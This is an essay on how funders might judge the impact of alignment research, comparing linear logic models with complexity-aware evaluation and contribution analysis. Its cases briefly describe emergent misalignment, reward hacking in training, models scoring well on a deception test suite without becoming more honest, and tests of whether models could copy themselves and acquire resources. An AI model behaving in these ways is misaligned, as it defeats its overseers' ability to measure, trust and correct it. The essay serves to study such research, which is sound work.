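# Complexity-aware alternatives to linear logic models for judging the impact of alignment research

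## What a linear logic model assumes, and how alignment research has its effects

Alignment research is meant to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Foundations, governments and AI companies fund this work and eventually want to know whether it made a difference. Program evaluators often begin by drawing a logic model, a diagram that runs in one direction from inputs through activities and outputs to outcomes and impact. Theory of change is a broader term for any explicit account of how and why someone expects an activity to lead to a result, including the assumptions behind each step. A logic model condenses a theory of change and usually leaves out those assumptions.

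The W.K. Kellogg Foundation, an American charitable funder, helped spread the logic model diagram with a handbook in 1998 and a companion guide in 2004. Carol Weiss, a Harvard scholar of how governments use research, popularized the phrase "theory of change" in the mid-1990s.

A linear logic model suits some work well, but much alignment research has its effects indirectly, through policy, people who change jobs, and shifts in what developers regard as normal practice. Evaluators in other fields, especially international development, faced the same problem and developed complexity-aware methods for cases where causes interact, many actors matter, and nobody can fully specify the results in advance.

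### One project drawn as a chain

The W.K. Kellogg Foundation's *Logic Model Development Guide* (2004) sets out five boxes. Inputs are the money, people and other resources a program has. Activities are what the program does with them, and outputs are the direct products. Outcomes are changes in the people the program serves, and impact is the wider change in organizations, communities or systems, which should occur within about seven to ten years, according to the guide. The boxes are read from left to right, with an "if ... then" linking each one to the next.

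Inoculation prompting, a technique for training language models, fits a linear logic model well. Fine-tuning a model (training it further on a chosen set of examples) often teaches it unwanted habits along with the wanted ones. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put a short instruction asking for the unwanted habit before the training examples, then removed it after training. The model mostly did not pick up the habit. In their simplest test, the examples answered math questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When each example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model later answered in English, still often in capitals. Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior.

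The more serious use is against emergent misalignment. This occurs when a model that learns one narrow bad practice, such as writing insecure code, also starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects, such as by voicing anti-human views. A single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", sharply reduced emergent misalignment for three sets of training data.

Suppose a foundation paid for the work. The chain then runs as follows: if the foundation makes the grant, the team can run the experiments; if the experiments succeed, the team publishes a paper; if the paper convinces an AI developer, the developer adopts the technique; and if the developer adopts it, its models become safer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it has in fact adopted the technique in training, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. The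 company uses it as a backstop, in case the model finds a way to score well without doing its task and the cheating leads to worse behavior. Evaluators call such adoption uptake, meaning the use of a research result by someone able to act on it.

On this telling the grant was a triumph.

### What the chain takes for granted

The diagram has one main path and leaves out anything else that influenced the developer's decision. Rogers (2008), in *Using Programme Theory to Evaluate Complicated and Complex Aspects of Interventions*, warns that using a simple logic model risks overstating what the program caused, because it omits these other influences.

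A linear logic model also needs an identifiable author for each result, and the inoculation case has several candidates. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, presented the same idea as Tan and colleagues, under the same main title and in the same month. They were affiliated with two training programs (Anthropic Fellows, and ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), the research group Redwood Research, and Anthropic itself. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic credits Tan and colleagues with the name, describes their study as concurrent, and lists further concurrent work by Azarbal and colleagues. This overlap makes it hard to tell which project made Claude safer. There was also no clear handover from researchers to developer, since some of the developer's staff were among the researchers.

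The arrows in a linear logic model also run only one way, whereas developers' findings feed back to outside researchers. Anthropic's researchers found that bluntly permitting a model to cheat taught it to cheat more often, and they recommended a milder wording that worked as well against the wider misbehavior. Outside researchers can now start from that wording. Rogers lists this kind of feedback separately in her classification because it can amplify a small early effect.

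A logic model also assumes stable goals, since it fixes its outcomes at the start. Rogers notes that when outcomes emerge along the way, nobody can choose the measures in advance, which makes a before-and-after comparison hard. Tan and colleagues, for example, were working on emergent misalignment, which researchers first described in 2025, so nobody listing a grant's intended outcomes in 2022 could have named it.

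An evaluator who scores the arrows one at a time also assumes that the value of each step doesn't depend on what happens in the others. But Anthropic reports that in some cases training for longer weakened the effect of inoculation. Whether adopting the technique makes a model safer therefore depends on how the developer adopts it, so the evaluator can't score the last arrow without first looking closely at the one before it.

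These objections apply more to how linear logic models are often used than to the models themselves. The Kellogg guide notes that a logic model "does not have to be linear", and Rogers collects published examples with parallel strands and loops. She sorts the aspects of a program into simple, complicated and complex, following Glouberman and Zimmerman, and would keep simple logic models for work that is tightly controlled and well understood, or for sketches that everyone knows are rough. She borrows the example of the postal service, where managers can agree on the goal and observe both the work and its results. The Kellogg guide's worked example is a family flight from Charleston to Des Moines. Parts of alignment research also suit a simple model, such as buying computing time or running a standard test on a new model. The trouble starts when a funder takes the diagram literally and sets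 targets from it, because a group with a target of six papers a year will produce six papers whether or not they are useful.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Anyone who does take the chain literally can put a probability on each arrow and multiply. Take the grant as given and count five steps: the team completes the experiments; the technique works in them; the team publishes a paper that the developer's staff read; the developer adopts the technique; the technique makes the developer's model safer. Give each step a probability of 0.7. Then

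0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17.

Five steps that are each fairly likely, at 0.7, have only a 0.17 chance of all happening. This multiplication is valid only if each 0.7 is the probability of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. If 0.7 is instead each step's overall probability, the chance of all five could be anywhere from 0, if at least one step fails in every case, to 0.7, if the steps always succeed or fail together. The result is also sensitive to the estimates, since 0.8 for each step gives 0.33 and 0.6 gives 0.08. It even depends on how the model divides the steps. Splitting the adoption step into two steps at 0.7 each lowers the result to 0.12, though nothing in the world has changed.

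The figure of 0.17 also supposes that there is no other way to the safer model. So add one. A member of the team may take a job at the developer and bring the technique along. This route has two steps of its own, the move and the persuading of new colleagues; let each have a probability of 0.7. It shares three steps with the paper route: the completed experiments, the positive result, and the technique's working in the real model. Once the positive result is in, each route leads to adoption with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

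1 − (0.51 × 0.51) ≈ 0.74.

Multiplying by the probability that all three shared steps succeed (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34) gives about a 0.25 chance of a safer model, which is about 50% higher than with the first route alone. A second five-step route that shared no steps with the first would have raised the chance to 0.31.

A grant adds less when the second route belongs to another team. Suppose an unconnected team with separate funding has its own five-step chain at 0.7 a step. The chance of a safer model is 0.31 with both teams at work and 0.17 without the grant. The grant adds 0.14, less than the 0.17 that the single chain predicts, and it would add almost nothing if the other team were nearly certain to succeed. So the chain's figure can be too low if the diagram omits some of a project's routes, or too high if others would have reached the result anyway. Both errors may well apply to inoculation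 prompting.

### Norms, people and policy

The most important indirect routes for alignment research are field norms, personnel flow and policy. Field norms are the practices that people in a field expect of one another, whether or not a rule requires them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), for example, urges researchers to back any claim of safety with a safety case (an organized argument from evidence) where they would now show a performance plot. If the advice caught on, it would change what reviewers demand of every later paper. Personnel flow is the movement of people between training programs, research groups, AI developers and governments. A trainee who helped write the Wichers paper and later joined a developer would bring skills and habits that would not show up in citations. Research can also affect policy without being cited. A civil servant who has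 read a dozen papers on models that cheat in their tests may write a reporting duty into a draft law and cite none of them.

The literature on that third route goes back to the 1970s, and most of it follows Weiss. *Evaluation for Decisions*, her 1987 address to the American Evaluation Association, started from a disappointment her audience shared, that evaluators deliver their reports and things go on much as they would have anyway. She argued that evaluators had been writing for a benevolent despot, a single decision maker who reads the findings and acts on them. Real decisions come out of bargaining among many parties, and no study answers all of those parties' questions. Some decisions are not made at any particular moment. Small steps in many offices close off options, or a new hire settles what the organization can do, and people see only in retrospect that a choice took place. Nobody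 requests a study at such times, so people act on what they already know.

In Weiss's account, ideas from research do reach officials. She cites research which found that the results of a single study rarely change the direction of the program it examined, but that officials strongly believe ideas from research influence them. Generalizations from many studies spread through staff briefings, expert commissions, newspapers, interest groups and networks of specialists, until everybody in the discussion takes them for granted. People may learn from them that something is going wrong, find better arguments for their side, or change their minds about what the problem is. Scholars call this the enlightenment function of research. In *Carrie Conaway recommends "Research for policy's sake"*, Conaway quotes Weiss's 1977 statement that officials turn to research less for solutions than "to orient themselves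 to problems". Elsewhere Weiss estimated that research takes five or ten years, possibly more, to have this influence.

Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, describe the linear picture, in which an individual with a question looks for evidence, weighs it and applies it to a decision. They call this instrumental use and think the field has overemphasized it. A logic model with a box marked "developer adopts technique" captures only instrumental use. If a hundred papers on deceptive models slowly persuade a ministry that models should be tested for deception, an evaluator of any one of those papers will find no adoption to report.

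The evidence for enlightenment is weaker than the idea's appeal suggests. Much of it is officials' own belief that research influences them, and Weiss observes that citing studies makes officials look rational, which gives them a motive to claim that influence. Her cases were public programs, where decisions involved many parties. An AI company training its own model is much closer to the single decision maker she thought rare in government, because a small team can read a paper and change the next training run. Her account probably applies fully to laws and field norms, but much less to training techniques, which the linear model may describe reasonably well.

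### Attribution, contribution and a catastrophe that did not happen

An evaluator who wants to credit a project has to choose between claiming attribution and claiming contribution. Attribution is a claim about how much of a change would not have occurred in the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the project. The 0.14 above is an attribution made in advance and stated in terms of probability. Contribution is the more modest claim that the project was one of the causes that together produced the change.

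Sometimes the only sensible claim about a paper is that it contributed to an outcome, not that the outcome depended on it. Suppose two teams publish the same technique, and either paper alone would have led a developer to adopt it. Removing just one paper would change nothing, so the counterfactual test credits neither team, even though the developer got the technique from their work. Rogers makes the general point that the counterfactual argument may be inappropriate when there are alternative ways to achieve an outcome. A contribution claim avoids this problem because it requires only that a paper belonged to a set of causes that were together sufficient (a "causal package" in contribution analysis). But this standard is easy to meet in a small field, where nearly everything contributes something to nearly everything else. A funder with money for one of two projects still needs to know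 which would make more difference, and that is a counterfactual question.

Neither kind of claim about the last box in the diagram can rest on observation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* describes the field's mission as ensuring that certain harms, such as the loss of human control over advanced AI, never occur. A vaccine trial can measure prevention by comparing thousands of people who had the injection with thousands who did not, but there is no second world without alignment research to compare with ours.

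Years without a catastrophe provide little evidence that alignment research worked. Suppose a body of research, if it works, cuts the chance of a catastrophe over a decade from 2 percent to 1 percent. The probability of a decade without a catastrophe is then 99 percent if the research worked and 98 percent if it did not. An evaluator who began at even odds on whether it worked would end the decade at 50.3 percent. The decade would also look the same if the danger had never been real, or if the catastrophe were to happen in year eleven.

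Evaluators therefore have to study earlier steps in the diagram, where they can observe whether a developer uses a technique, which practices have become routine, who has moved where, and what a rule says. For inoculation prompting, they could ask Anthropic how it applies the method and test whether models trained that way misbehave less. They would need to test a wide range of instructions, because Tan and colleagues found that some instructions still brought out broad misbehavior in inoculated models. They would have to argue from a theory of change how far any of this lowers the chance of a catastrophe, writing down each assumption so that critics can examine it.

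## Simple, complicated and complex problems as a guide to choosing a method

A linear logic model describes some parts of a project well and others badly. An evaluator who can tell these parts apart can keep the model where it works and use a more elaborate method only where it doesn't. One widely used way to do this comes from *Complicated and Complex Systems* (Glouberman and Zimmerman, 2002), a discussion paper on Canadian health care that divides problems into simple, complicated and complex and gives an everyday example of each.

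Following a recipe is a simple problem. A cook needs no particular expertise, because other people have tested the recipe, and the best recipes give good results every time. Sending a rocket to the Moon is a complicated problem. Engineers need formulas, but they also need expertise in many fields and a way to coordinate it. Rockets are alike in the ways that matter, so one successful launch makes people more confident that the next will succeed. Raising a child is a complex problem. Raising one child gives parents experience but doesn't assure success with the next. Expert advice can help, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

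A problem is complex when one success gives people little guidance for the next attempt. The number of parts doesn't decide this, since a rocket has far more parts than a family. Attempts to solve a complex problem also tend to change it. Glouberman and Zimmerman describe officials who give an overcrowded emergency room more money, taken from less urgent services. Patients who can no longer get those services then turn up in the emergency room.

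Their evidence that labelling a problem correctly leads to better results is weak. They compare France, whose health system the World Health Organization ranked first in 2000, with Canada, which ranked thirtieth, and suggest France did better partly because it avoided drastic restructuring. A comparison of two countries can't establish that, and they acknowledge that France may have succeeded inadvertently.

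### Cynefin

Managers use a similar scheme called Cynefin (a Welsh word meaning roughly "habitat"), which David Snowden began developing at IBM in 1999. *The new dynamics of strategy* (Kurtz and Snowden, 2003) described it in detail, and *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making* (Snowden and Boone, 2007) presented it to executives with new labels. Both versions sort situations by how cause relates to effect and recommend an order of action for each.

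| Link between cause and effect | Label in 2003 | Label in 2007 | Order of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain to everyone | Known | Simple | Sense, categorize, respond |
| Stable, but it takes expertise to find | Knowable | Complicated | Sense, analyze, respond |
| Clear only in retrospect | Complex | Complex | Probe, sense, respond |
| Impossible to make out | Chaos | Chaotic | Act, sense, respond |

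Probing means running small experiments that can fail safely before committing to a course of action. Chaotic situations have no counterpart in Glouberman and Zimmerman's scheme. A developer whose model was attacking outside computers would be in a chaotic situation, and would have to shut the model down before anyone studied the cause.

Cynefin also has a fifth domain, disorder, for cases where people can't agree which of the other four they are in. Kurtz and Snowden found that people then treat the problem as one that calls for the kind of work they are good at. Those who like stable order propose rules, experts propose research, and politicians widen their contacts. The more important the issue, the harder people seem to push their own interpretation. This is likely in alignment research, since a funder's finance staff, a technical reviewer and a policy advocate could each describe the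 same grant in the terms that suit them.

Kurtz and Snowden say that the value of Cynefin lies more in its effect on the people who use it than in empirical verification. It can therefore help start a discussion about a project but is poorly suited to settling one. An evaluator who wants a label that evidence could overturn does better to ask, as Glouberman and Zimmerman do, whether experience carries over from one attempt to the next. Kurtz and Snowden also give a useful warning about what they call retrospective coherence. Once a pattern has settled, the path to it looks logical, though many other outcomes would have looked equally logical afterwards. A tidy history of how some safety practice spread is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have planned it.

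### Labeling parts of a program

For evaluators, the most useful version is Rogers's 2008 proposal to apply the labels to aspects of a program rather than the whole, since a complex program may well have simple parts. She calls a program complicated in some respect when several organizations share the work, several causal strands must all succeed, or different strands work in different places. She calls it complex in some respect when feedback or thresholds make effects disproportionate to their causes, or when outcomes emerge as the program runs.

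The campaign against river blindness in Africa was complicated because it involved eleven national governments, four international sponsors and many companies and charities. But scientists knew which worm caused the disease and how to interrupt its life cycle, so Rogers thinks a single logic model could have served the whole campaign, with each country reporting its own data. In another of her examples, a maternal health service had to succeed at both advising parents on nutrition and building their confidence, though these aims sometimes conflicted. The staff wanted the diagram to show both aims, to explain why they couldn't simply push the nutrition message harder.

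Each aspect calls for a different change of method. Where several strands must all succeed, the evaluator collects data on each one. Where different strands work in different places, the evaluator compares places, as in realist evaluation. Where there is feedback, the evaluator needs early evidence of small changes and continued tracking, and causal loop diagrams can show where to look. Where outcomes emerge along the way, the evaluator redraws the logic model whenever the program changes, as in developmental evaluation.

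### Three alignment cases

Suppose researchers find that the scoring script in a test suite for deceptive behavior counts a model's refusal to answer as an honest answer. Fixing this is a simple problem, because anyone who corrects the script and reruns the tests will get the same scores.

The label becomes disputable once developers act on the scores. If a developer trains its models to do well on the repaired suite, they may pass without being any more honest than before. An evaluator could check by testing the developer's earlier and later models on new questions that the developer has never seen. If scores rise on the repaired suite but not on the new questions, the label "simple" fits the repair but not its effect on the developer.

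Getting a method to work across several developers' systems looks like a complicated problem. For example, specialists at each company would have to adapt inoculation prompting to their own training data and tools, and Anthropic found that the wording of the instruction matters. One could argue that the problem is complex instead, because companies' systems differ so much that a method's success at one is weak evidence that it will work at another.

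Records of how long each company took would help to settle this. If each company needed less time than the one before, experience would seem to be carrying over. But there are few developers to observe. If experience made no difference and every order were equally likely, three companies would still show this pattern one time in six. Five companies would show it only one time in 120, so the pattern would be much better evidence with five, although the later companies might have had better engineers.

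Changing what a field regards as acceptable looks like a complex problem. One example is the proposal that researchers should back any claim of safety with a safety case. Each group that complies makes it more awkward for others not to, and researchers may reinterpret the requirement as it spreads, so nobody can predict what the settled norm will be.

The dispute here is over how much power a few institutions have. If the leading conferences rejected every paper that lacked a safety case, the change might be closer to following a recipe. Kurtz and Snowden say that people can move a system from complexity to order and keep it there. An evaluator could compare papers at those conferences with papers by the same researchers elsewhere. If safety cases appeared only where the rule applied, the conferences would have gained compliance without changing the norm. If people who know the field could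 repeatedly predict how many groups would adopt such practices, the problem would be more orderly than the label "complex" implies.

Such checks matter because it is easy to call something complex when it is only slow and messy. *Chaos, complexity and complicatedness* makes a similar objection to education researchers' use of complexity theory, arguing that complex and chaotic systems in physical science have highly specific characteristics. Simon Hearn of the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, offered a more detailed set of questions, reported in the Institute of Medicine's *Evaluation Design for Complex Global Initiatives* (2014). He asks whether a program's objectives, governance and implementation stay fixed, whether the program is necessary for its results and sufficient for them, and whether its path of change is predictable. Two people who disagree about whether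 a program is complex may find that they differ on only one of these six questions, and can then look for evidence on that one.

### Short causal chains and diffuse factors

People who work on AI safety often ask how a project directly reduces existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, two AI safety researchers, argued in 2022 that this well-intentioned question leaves too much out. Their argument has four premises:

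1. The AI research community and the organizations that build AI are complex systems, whose parts interact through feedback.
2. In complex systems, accidents result from many contributing factors acting together, and no single root cause explains them.
3. Some of the most important factors are diffuse. They change the likelihood of many outcomes, but nobody can trace a particular outcome to them. Safety culture, the general attitude toward safety in an organization or field, is one of these.
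4. Someone who asks only for a short causal chain from a project to lower risk will overlook projects that work through diffuse factors.

They conclude that people who choose projects this way will neglect some of the most valuable work. They use smoking as an analogy. Nobody can be sure that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer, yet not smoking is clearly a good way to avoid cancer. They also cite Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who has advised on hazardous technologies in many industries and who considers safety culture the most important factor to fix to prevent accidents.

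The smoking analogy shows that diffuse causes can matter a great deal, but epidemiologists could compare large numbers of smokers and nonsmokers. Hendrycks and Woodside accept that nobody can run such a comparison for existential risk, and they propose relying on factors that have reliably helped in similar settings. The argument for safety culture therefore depends on how closely an AI company resembles, for example, a power plant operator. Both face pressure to deliver quickly, and both employ people who may be afraid to report faults. But plant operators learned much of what they know from accidents, and an AI company might not survive the accident it most needed to learn from. A careful company may also fall behind a careless rival.

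The fourth premise is about short chains, but a logic model can be longer. A funder could draw one that runs through safety culture, in which training makes engineers more willing to report faults, managers hear about the faults before release, and the company fixes them. The argument is convincing against limiting a logic model to two or three steps, but less so against using one at all.

Hendrycks and Woodside also want to keep causal reasoning. They warn that research with a remote link to its goal may drift away from that goal, especially if the people doing it never cared much about it. Even researchers who began with existential risk in mind may come to pursue proxy goals that no longer bear on it. For example, a group that a foundation pays to improve safety culture might start by counting workshop attendance and, three years later, exist mainly to run workshops. Hendrycks and Woodside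 propose that researchers and funders who do care about the risk keep checking that the work is still relevant. To do that, they need some account of how the work is supposed to lower risk, which a logic model provides.

### The case for the linear model

A linear logic model is cheap. A team can draw one in an afternoon, and a reviewer can read it in a few minutes.

It also exposes weak steps. Suppose four steps in a chain each have a probability of 0.9 and the fifth, adoption by a developer, has a probability of 0.2, each given that the earlier steps succeed. The chance of the whole chain succeeding is about 0.13. Making one of the strong steps certain raises it only to about 0.15, while doubling the chance of adoption raises it to about 0.26. The figures are guesses, but a team that sees this pattern will probably spend its next month talking to developers instead of polishing its experiments.

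A standard diagram helps with comparison too. A funder with forty proposals can ask every applicant to say who will use the result and why. The answers are comparable only if the funder divides the steps the same way for everyone, since splitting a step can change the product.

The alternatives cost more, and it isn't always clear what they deliver. Michael Bamberger, writing for the development evaluation organization 3ie, recommends a "complexity-responsive" evaluation in five steps. Evaluators map how complex a program is, break it into components, evaluate each component with a conventional design, put the findings back together, and assess the program's contribution to wider goals. He says that most evaluations stop after judging the components, although many programs get good ratings on every component and have no measurable effect on their broader objectives. But he also says there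 is no standard way to put the findings back together, so the step that is supposed to justify the extra expense depends heavily on judgment. Renger, Renger and colleagues (2023), in *A comparative case study illustrating the influence of a system perspective*, similarly urge evaluators of complex programs to assess what emerges from the interaction of the components. Their evidence comes from one simple and one complex intervention at a single research center.

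Bamberger would use a checklist at the start to decide whether a program is complex enough to justify the extra time and money. Rick Davies, an evaluator, objected in a comment that the checklist ignored existing work on measuring complexity, and that complexity is largely subjective. He also thought complexity theory had produced little for the effort put into it. Bamberger agrees that something one group finds complex may seem simple to another. The checklist score is therefore of little use unless people with different views of the program fill it in separately and compare their answers.

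Economists have had a similar dispute over the linear model of innovation. In that model, innovation starts with basic research, continues through applied research and development, and ends with production and diffusion (UNU-MERIT, *The Linear Model of Innovation*). The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg wrote in 1991 that "Everyone knows that the linear model of innovation is dead" (quoted approvingly in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2022). Balconi, Brusoni and Orsenigo (2010), in *In defence of the linear model*, replied that many critics attack a caricature. They accept some of the criticisms, but argue that many of these fit easily into a refined version of the model. They also argue that the model doesn't imply any particular policy without further assumptions.

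The linear model of innovation is a claim about where new technology comes from, whereas a logic model describes one program, so a defense of the first doesn't automatically support the second. The point about neutrality does apply to logic models, because one that links a paper to a safer AI model gives a funder no reason to neglect safety culture unless the funder also assumes that it shows every route worth funding. The point about refinement applies less well. Evaluators can add strands and feedback to answer each criticism, but the reasons for using a logic model were that it was quick to draw and easy to compare with others, and every addition makes it less so.

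### When a logic model is enough

These arguments suggest that a logic model is enough for a part of a project if people who have done similar work can predict how that part will turn out, and if nothing missing from the diagram would change the decision the evaluation is meant to inform. A logic model is enough for a funder to decide whether to pay for the repair of a test suite, but not whether to continue a five-year effort to change a field norm.

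The main objection to the rule is that evaluators can't know whether something missing from the diagram would change the decision until they have studied it, which is the work the rule was supposed to spare them. Glouberman and Zimmerman retell the joke about a drunk who lost his keys down the block but searches under a lamppost because the light is better. A funder who follows the rule could make the same mistake by judging projects only on effects that are easy to chart, and then favoring projects that have such effects.

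A funder can reduce this danger by randomly choosing one in ten of the grants that seemed to need only a logic model and having someone look for effects missing from the diagram. If reviewers keep finding important ones, the funder is applying the rule too generously. But this works only for effects that appear within a few years. If a grant slowly changes what researchers expect of one another, the funder may make many more decisions on the same basis before anyone notices.

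## Contribution analysis, tested on frontier safety policies

When a grant has important effects that its logic model left out, the funder still has to judge them, and other people have usually helped cause them. Contribution analysis is a widely used method for judging a project's part in such effects. John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator who worked with the federal auditor general, introduced it in 1999. An evaluator using it writes out a theory of change, collects evidence on each link, looks for other explanations of the result, and then makes a reasoned case for what part the project played.

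The frontier safety policies of AI developers are a good test of contribution analysis. In these policies, companies name capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. They promise to test their models for these capabilities and set out the safeguards they will need if a model has them. Researchers were already working on such tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, when the first policies came out in 2023. Contribution analysis can be used to assess whether their research helped produce the policies.

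### The six steps

BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* describes Mayne's steps roughly as follows:

1. Set out the cause-and-effect question and decide how confident the answer has to be. Check that an important contribution is plausible for a project of this size, and consider stopping if it isn't.
2. Develop a theory of change, with its assumptions, the risks to them, and the points that people dispute.
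3. Gather the existing evidence on the results, on the links between them, and on other influences.
4. Assemble a "contribution story" and find its weakest links.
5. Seek additional evidence on those links, for example from interviews or case studies.
6. Revise the story, and go back to step 4 or step 2 if it still has gaps.

To meet the modest standard of proof, the evaluator needs a story that "a reasonable person will be more likely to agree with". Ton (2024), in *CDI@10*, considers step 4 the key to the design. He would concentrate the remaining effort on "causal hotspots", the parts of the theory that a critical insider or a skeptical outsider is most likely to challenge.

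### Causal packages and the INUS condition

Mayne assumed that a project produces a result only as part of a causal package, a set of causes and conditions that together suffice for it. He took this logic from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who argued in *Causes and Conditions* (1965) that what people call a cause is often an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions, where the set itself is unnecessary but sufficient for the effect.

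Mackie's example was a house fire that began with a short circuit. The short circuit alone could not have burned the house down, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. Together these conditions were enough, and the others would not have been enough without the short circuit. But the set was unnecessary, since an overturned oil stove might have burned the house down instead.

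The same logic applies to safety policies. Suppose a company publishes a policy whenever

(R and S and G) or L,

where R is research that supplies usable tests, S is staff who want a policy, G is government pressure, and L is a law that requires one. Research is then an INUS cause. It achieves nothing without S and G, those two achieve nothing without it, and a law would have done the job anyway.

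An INUS claim still contains a counterfactual, although Mayne presented his method as an alternative to counterfactual designs. Calling research a necessary part of its package implies that staff and government pressure would not have been enough without it. *Causal Claims in Contribution Analysis* (Palenberg, 2023) traces how Mayne's thinking changed on whether the method could, or should, address counterfactual questions. The counterfactual inside a package is at least smaller, and an evaluator can sometimes check it by finding a case where everything else was present but the research was missing.

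### Tools for weighing rivals and evidence

Mayne left evaluators free to choose their methods, and others have since proposed more detailed procedures. The Relevant Explanation Finder, which Lemire, Nielsen and Dybdal proposed in 2012, is a worksheet for rival explanations. The evaluator lists each factor that might account for the result, says how it relates to the project, names the traces it should have left if it had an effect, and then rates its influence. A team that used the worksheet on a public health program in primary schools found it helpful but wanted simpler criteria.

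Evidence tables do a similar job for the links in the theory of change. *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026) presents a template, adapted from Delahais and Toulemonde, in which each row holds one piece of evidence about one link. The columns record its source, whether it confirms or refutes the link, which causal package it bears on, and how strong it is. A reader who disagrees with the conclusion can then trace the disagreement to a particular row.

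Nested theories of change make a complicated case easier to follow. The evaluator draws one simple diagram for the whole change and a more detailed one for each route or group of people within it. For safety policies, one nested theory might cover what happened inside a single company, and another might cover how governments took up the idea.

### From performance reports to causal claims

Mayne originally wanted managers to use contribution analysis to turn monitoring data they already had into a credible "performance story", with little new data collection. According to Nielsen and Lemire, he doesn't seem to have been trying to settle questions of cause at that stage. By 2011 he was offering the method as a way to evaluate complex programs where a controlled trial was impractical or impossible. Interest grew after a European conference in 2010, and in 2012 he proposed INUS causes as the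 grounds for contribution claims. From about 2017 he and others devoted much of their effort to explaining what justifies such claims. Mayne was a practitioner, and most of this theory came after people were already using the method.

Nielsen and Lemire searched ten evaluation journals from 2001 to 2023 and found 202 articles. They kept the 33 that explicitly applied or discussed contribution analysis and added 20 publications by Mayne. Their search left out journals in fields such as public health and development, where many applications appear. They studied how the method changed, so their review doesn't show how often its users reached the right answer. They also cite a suggestion by the evaluation scholar McDavid that some studies are contribution analyses in name only.

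The World Bank had a similar worry about its own work, since an internal assessment found that its evaluators underused the method or used it inconsistently. Ton, Delahais and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice*, set out what good use of each step looks like. As the World Bank summarizes the guidance, evaluators should:

- explain how the change came about before asking what the project had to do with it;
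- move back and forth between theory, evidence and rival explanations, so that the theory of change ends up as an explanation of the change;
- bring in people with different views at every step, especially when defining the theory and refining the claims;
- repeat steps as needed.

Starting from the change is the most useful of these requirements. An evaluator who starts from the project tends to find its influence everywhere. Delahais says in *Contribution analysis* that working backwards from the change reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of overestimating a contribution.

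The requirement to include many views is more debatable. Mayne (2019), in *Revisiting Contribution Analysis*, argued that stakeholders' opinions about the contribution are not central to reaching a claim. The two positions are compatible if evaluators ask participants what happened and then judge the contribution from the evidence. This distinction matters for safety policies because the people who know most about how companies wrote them worked for those companies or for groups that hoped to influence the policies.

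### Research that reached forests through standards

Evaluators have already applied the method to research. Delahais and Toulemonde examined whether two forestry research centers had contributed to sustainable forest management in six countries of the Congo Basin. They interviewed stakeholders to build a theory of change with five routes from research to practice, and included the efforts of international charities as another influence. They then tested the theory with 65 interviews, 130 documents and three case studies, which covered Cameroon, forest management, and forest products other than timber.

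The centers' researchers contributed most by influencing documents that other people had to follow, namely national management standards and the criteria that timber companies must meet for certification. Outside reviewers provided a safeguard by questioning the main findings and examining the evidence behind them. But the evaluators had no comparison group, so their conclusion depends on how well they dealt with rival explanations.

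Delahais gives another example, simplified from a real evaluation, of a foundation that supports life sciences research. The evaluators identified eight ways the foundation helped, and its support made more difference where several occurred together. Besides paying for work, a grant made a project more credible, which could attract other funders. The foundation also contributed more by backing research teams than by backing institutions. A funder can act on a finding like that without a figure for total impact.

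Contribution analysis is slow, however, and Downes and colleagues merged its opening steps and narrowed the scope when they evaluated research at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. They found the method useful for assessing the intermediate effects of research, which are the most anyone can hope to observe in alignment research.

### How the safety policies came about

Following the guidance, the analysis of frontier safety policies should start with the change itself.

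In early 2023, ARC Evals, a small team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested whether early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could acquire resources and copy themselves to other computers. It concluded that the models could not do so reliably. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published that May by Shevlane and colleagues, argued that developers should use tests for dangerous capabilities when deciding whether to train or release a model. Its authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as well as outside researchers.

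In July, seven companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would test their systems before release, but they named no level of danger at which they would stop. Anthropic published the first policy with such levels in September and called it a responsible scaling policy. A week later ARC Evals, which was renamed METR in December, published its own account of the general idea. In October the British government, which was about to host an international summit on AI safety, asked leading companies to publish their safety policies and listed "responsible capability scaling" among the practices to cover. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December.

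Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024. Four days later, around a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. By March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI later called for a safety framework from developers of the most capable models. Companies may sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

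### The case in six steps

Step 1 is to set the question, which requires choosing an outcome. A good question is whether research on dangerous-capability evaluations contributed to developers' decisions to publish policies that tie safeguards to test results. This outcome is less distant than "safer AI" and harder to achieve than "companies talk about safety". A contribution is plausible even though ARC Evals was tiny, because two of the leading companies had let it test their models. Moderate confidence is enough for a funder deciding whether to support more research of this kind.

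**The theory of change.** For step 2, an evaluator can use a model of behavior that *Contribution Analysis and Estimating the Size of Effects* (Ton, Mayne and colleagues, 2019) recommends. In this model, people or organizations change what they do only when they have the capability, motivation and opportunity. Research on evaluations would have supplied the capability, since a company can't promise to act at a threshold it can't measure. Government pressure, competition and the convictions of staff would have supplied the motivation, and the summits would have supplied the opportunity by giving companies an occasion to publish their policies.

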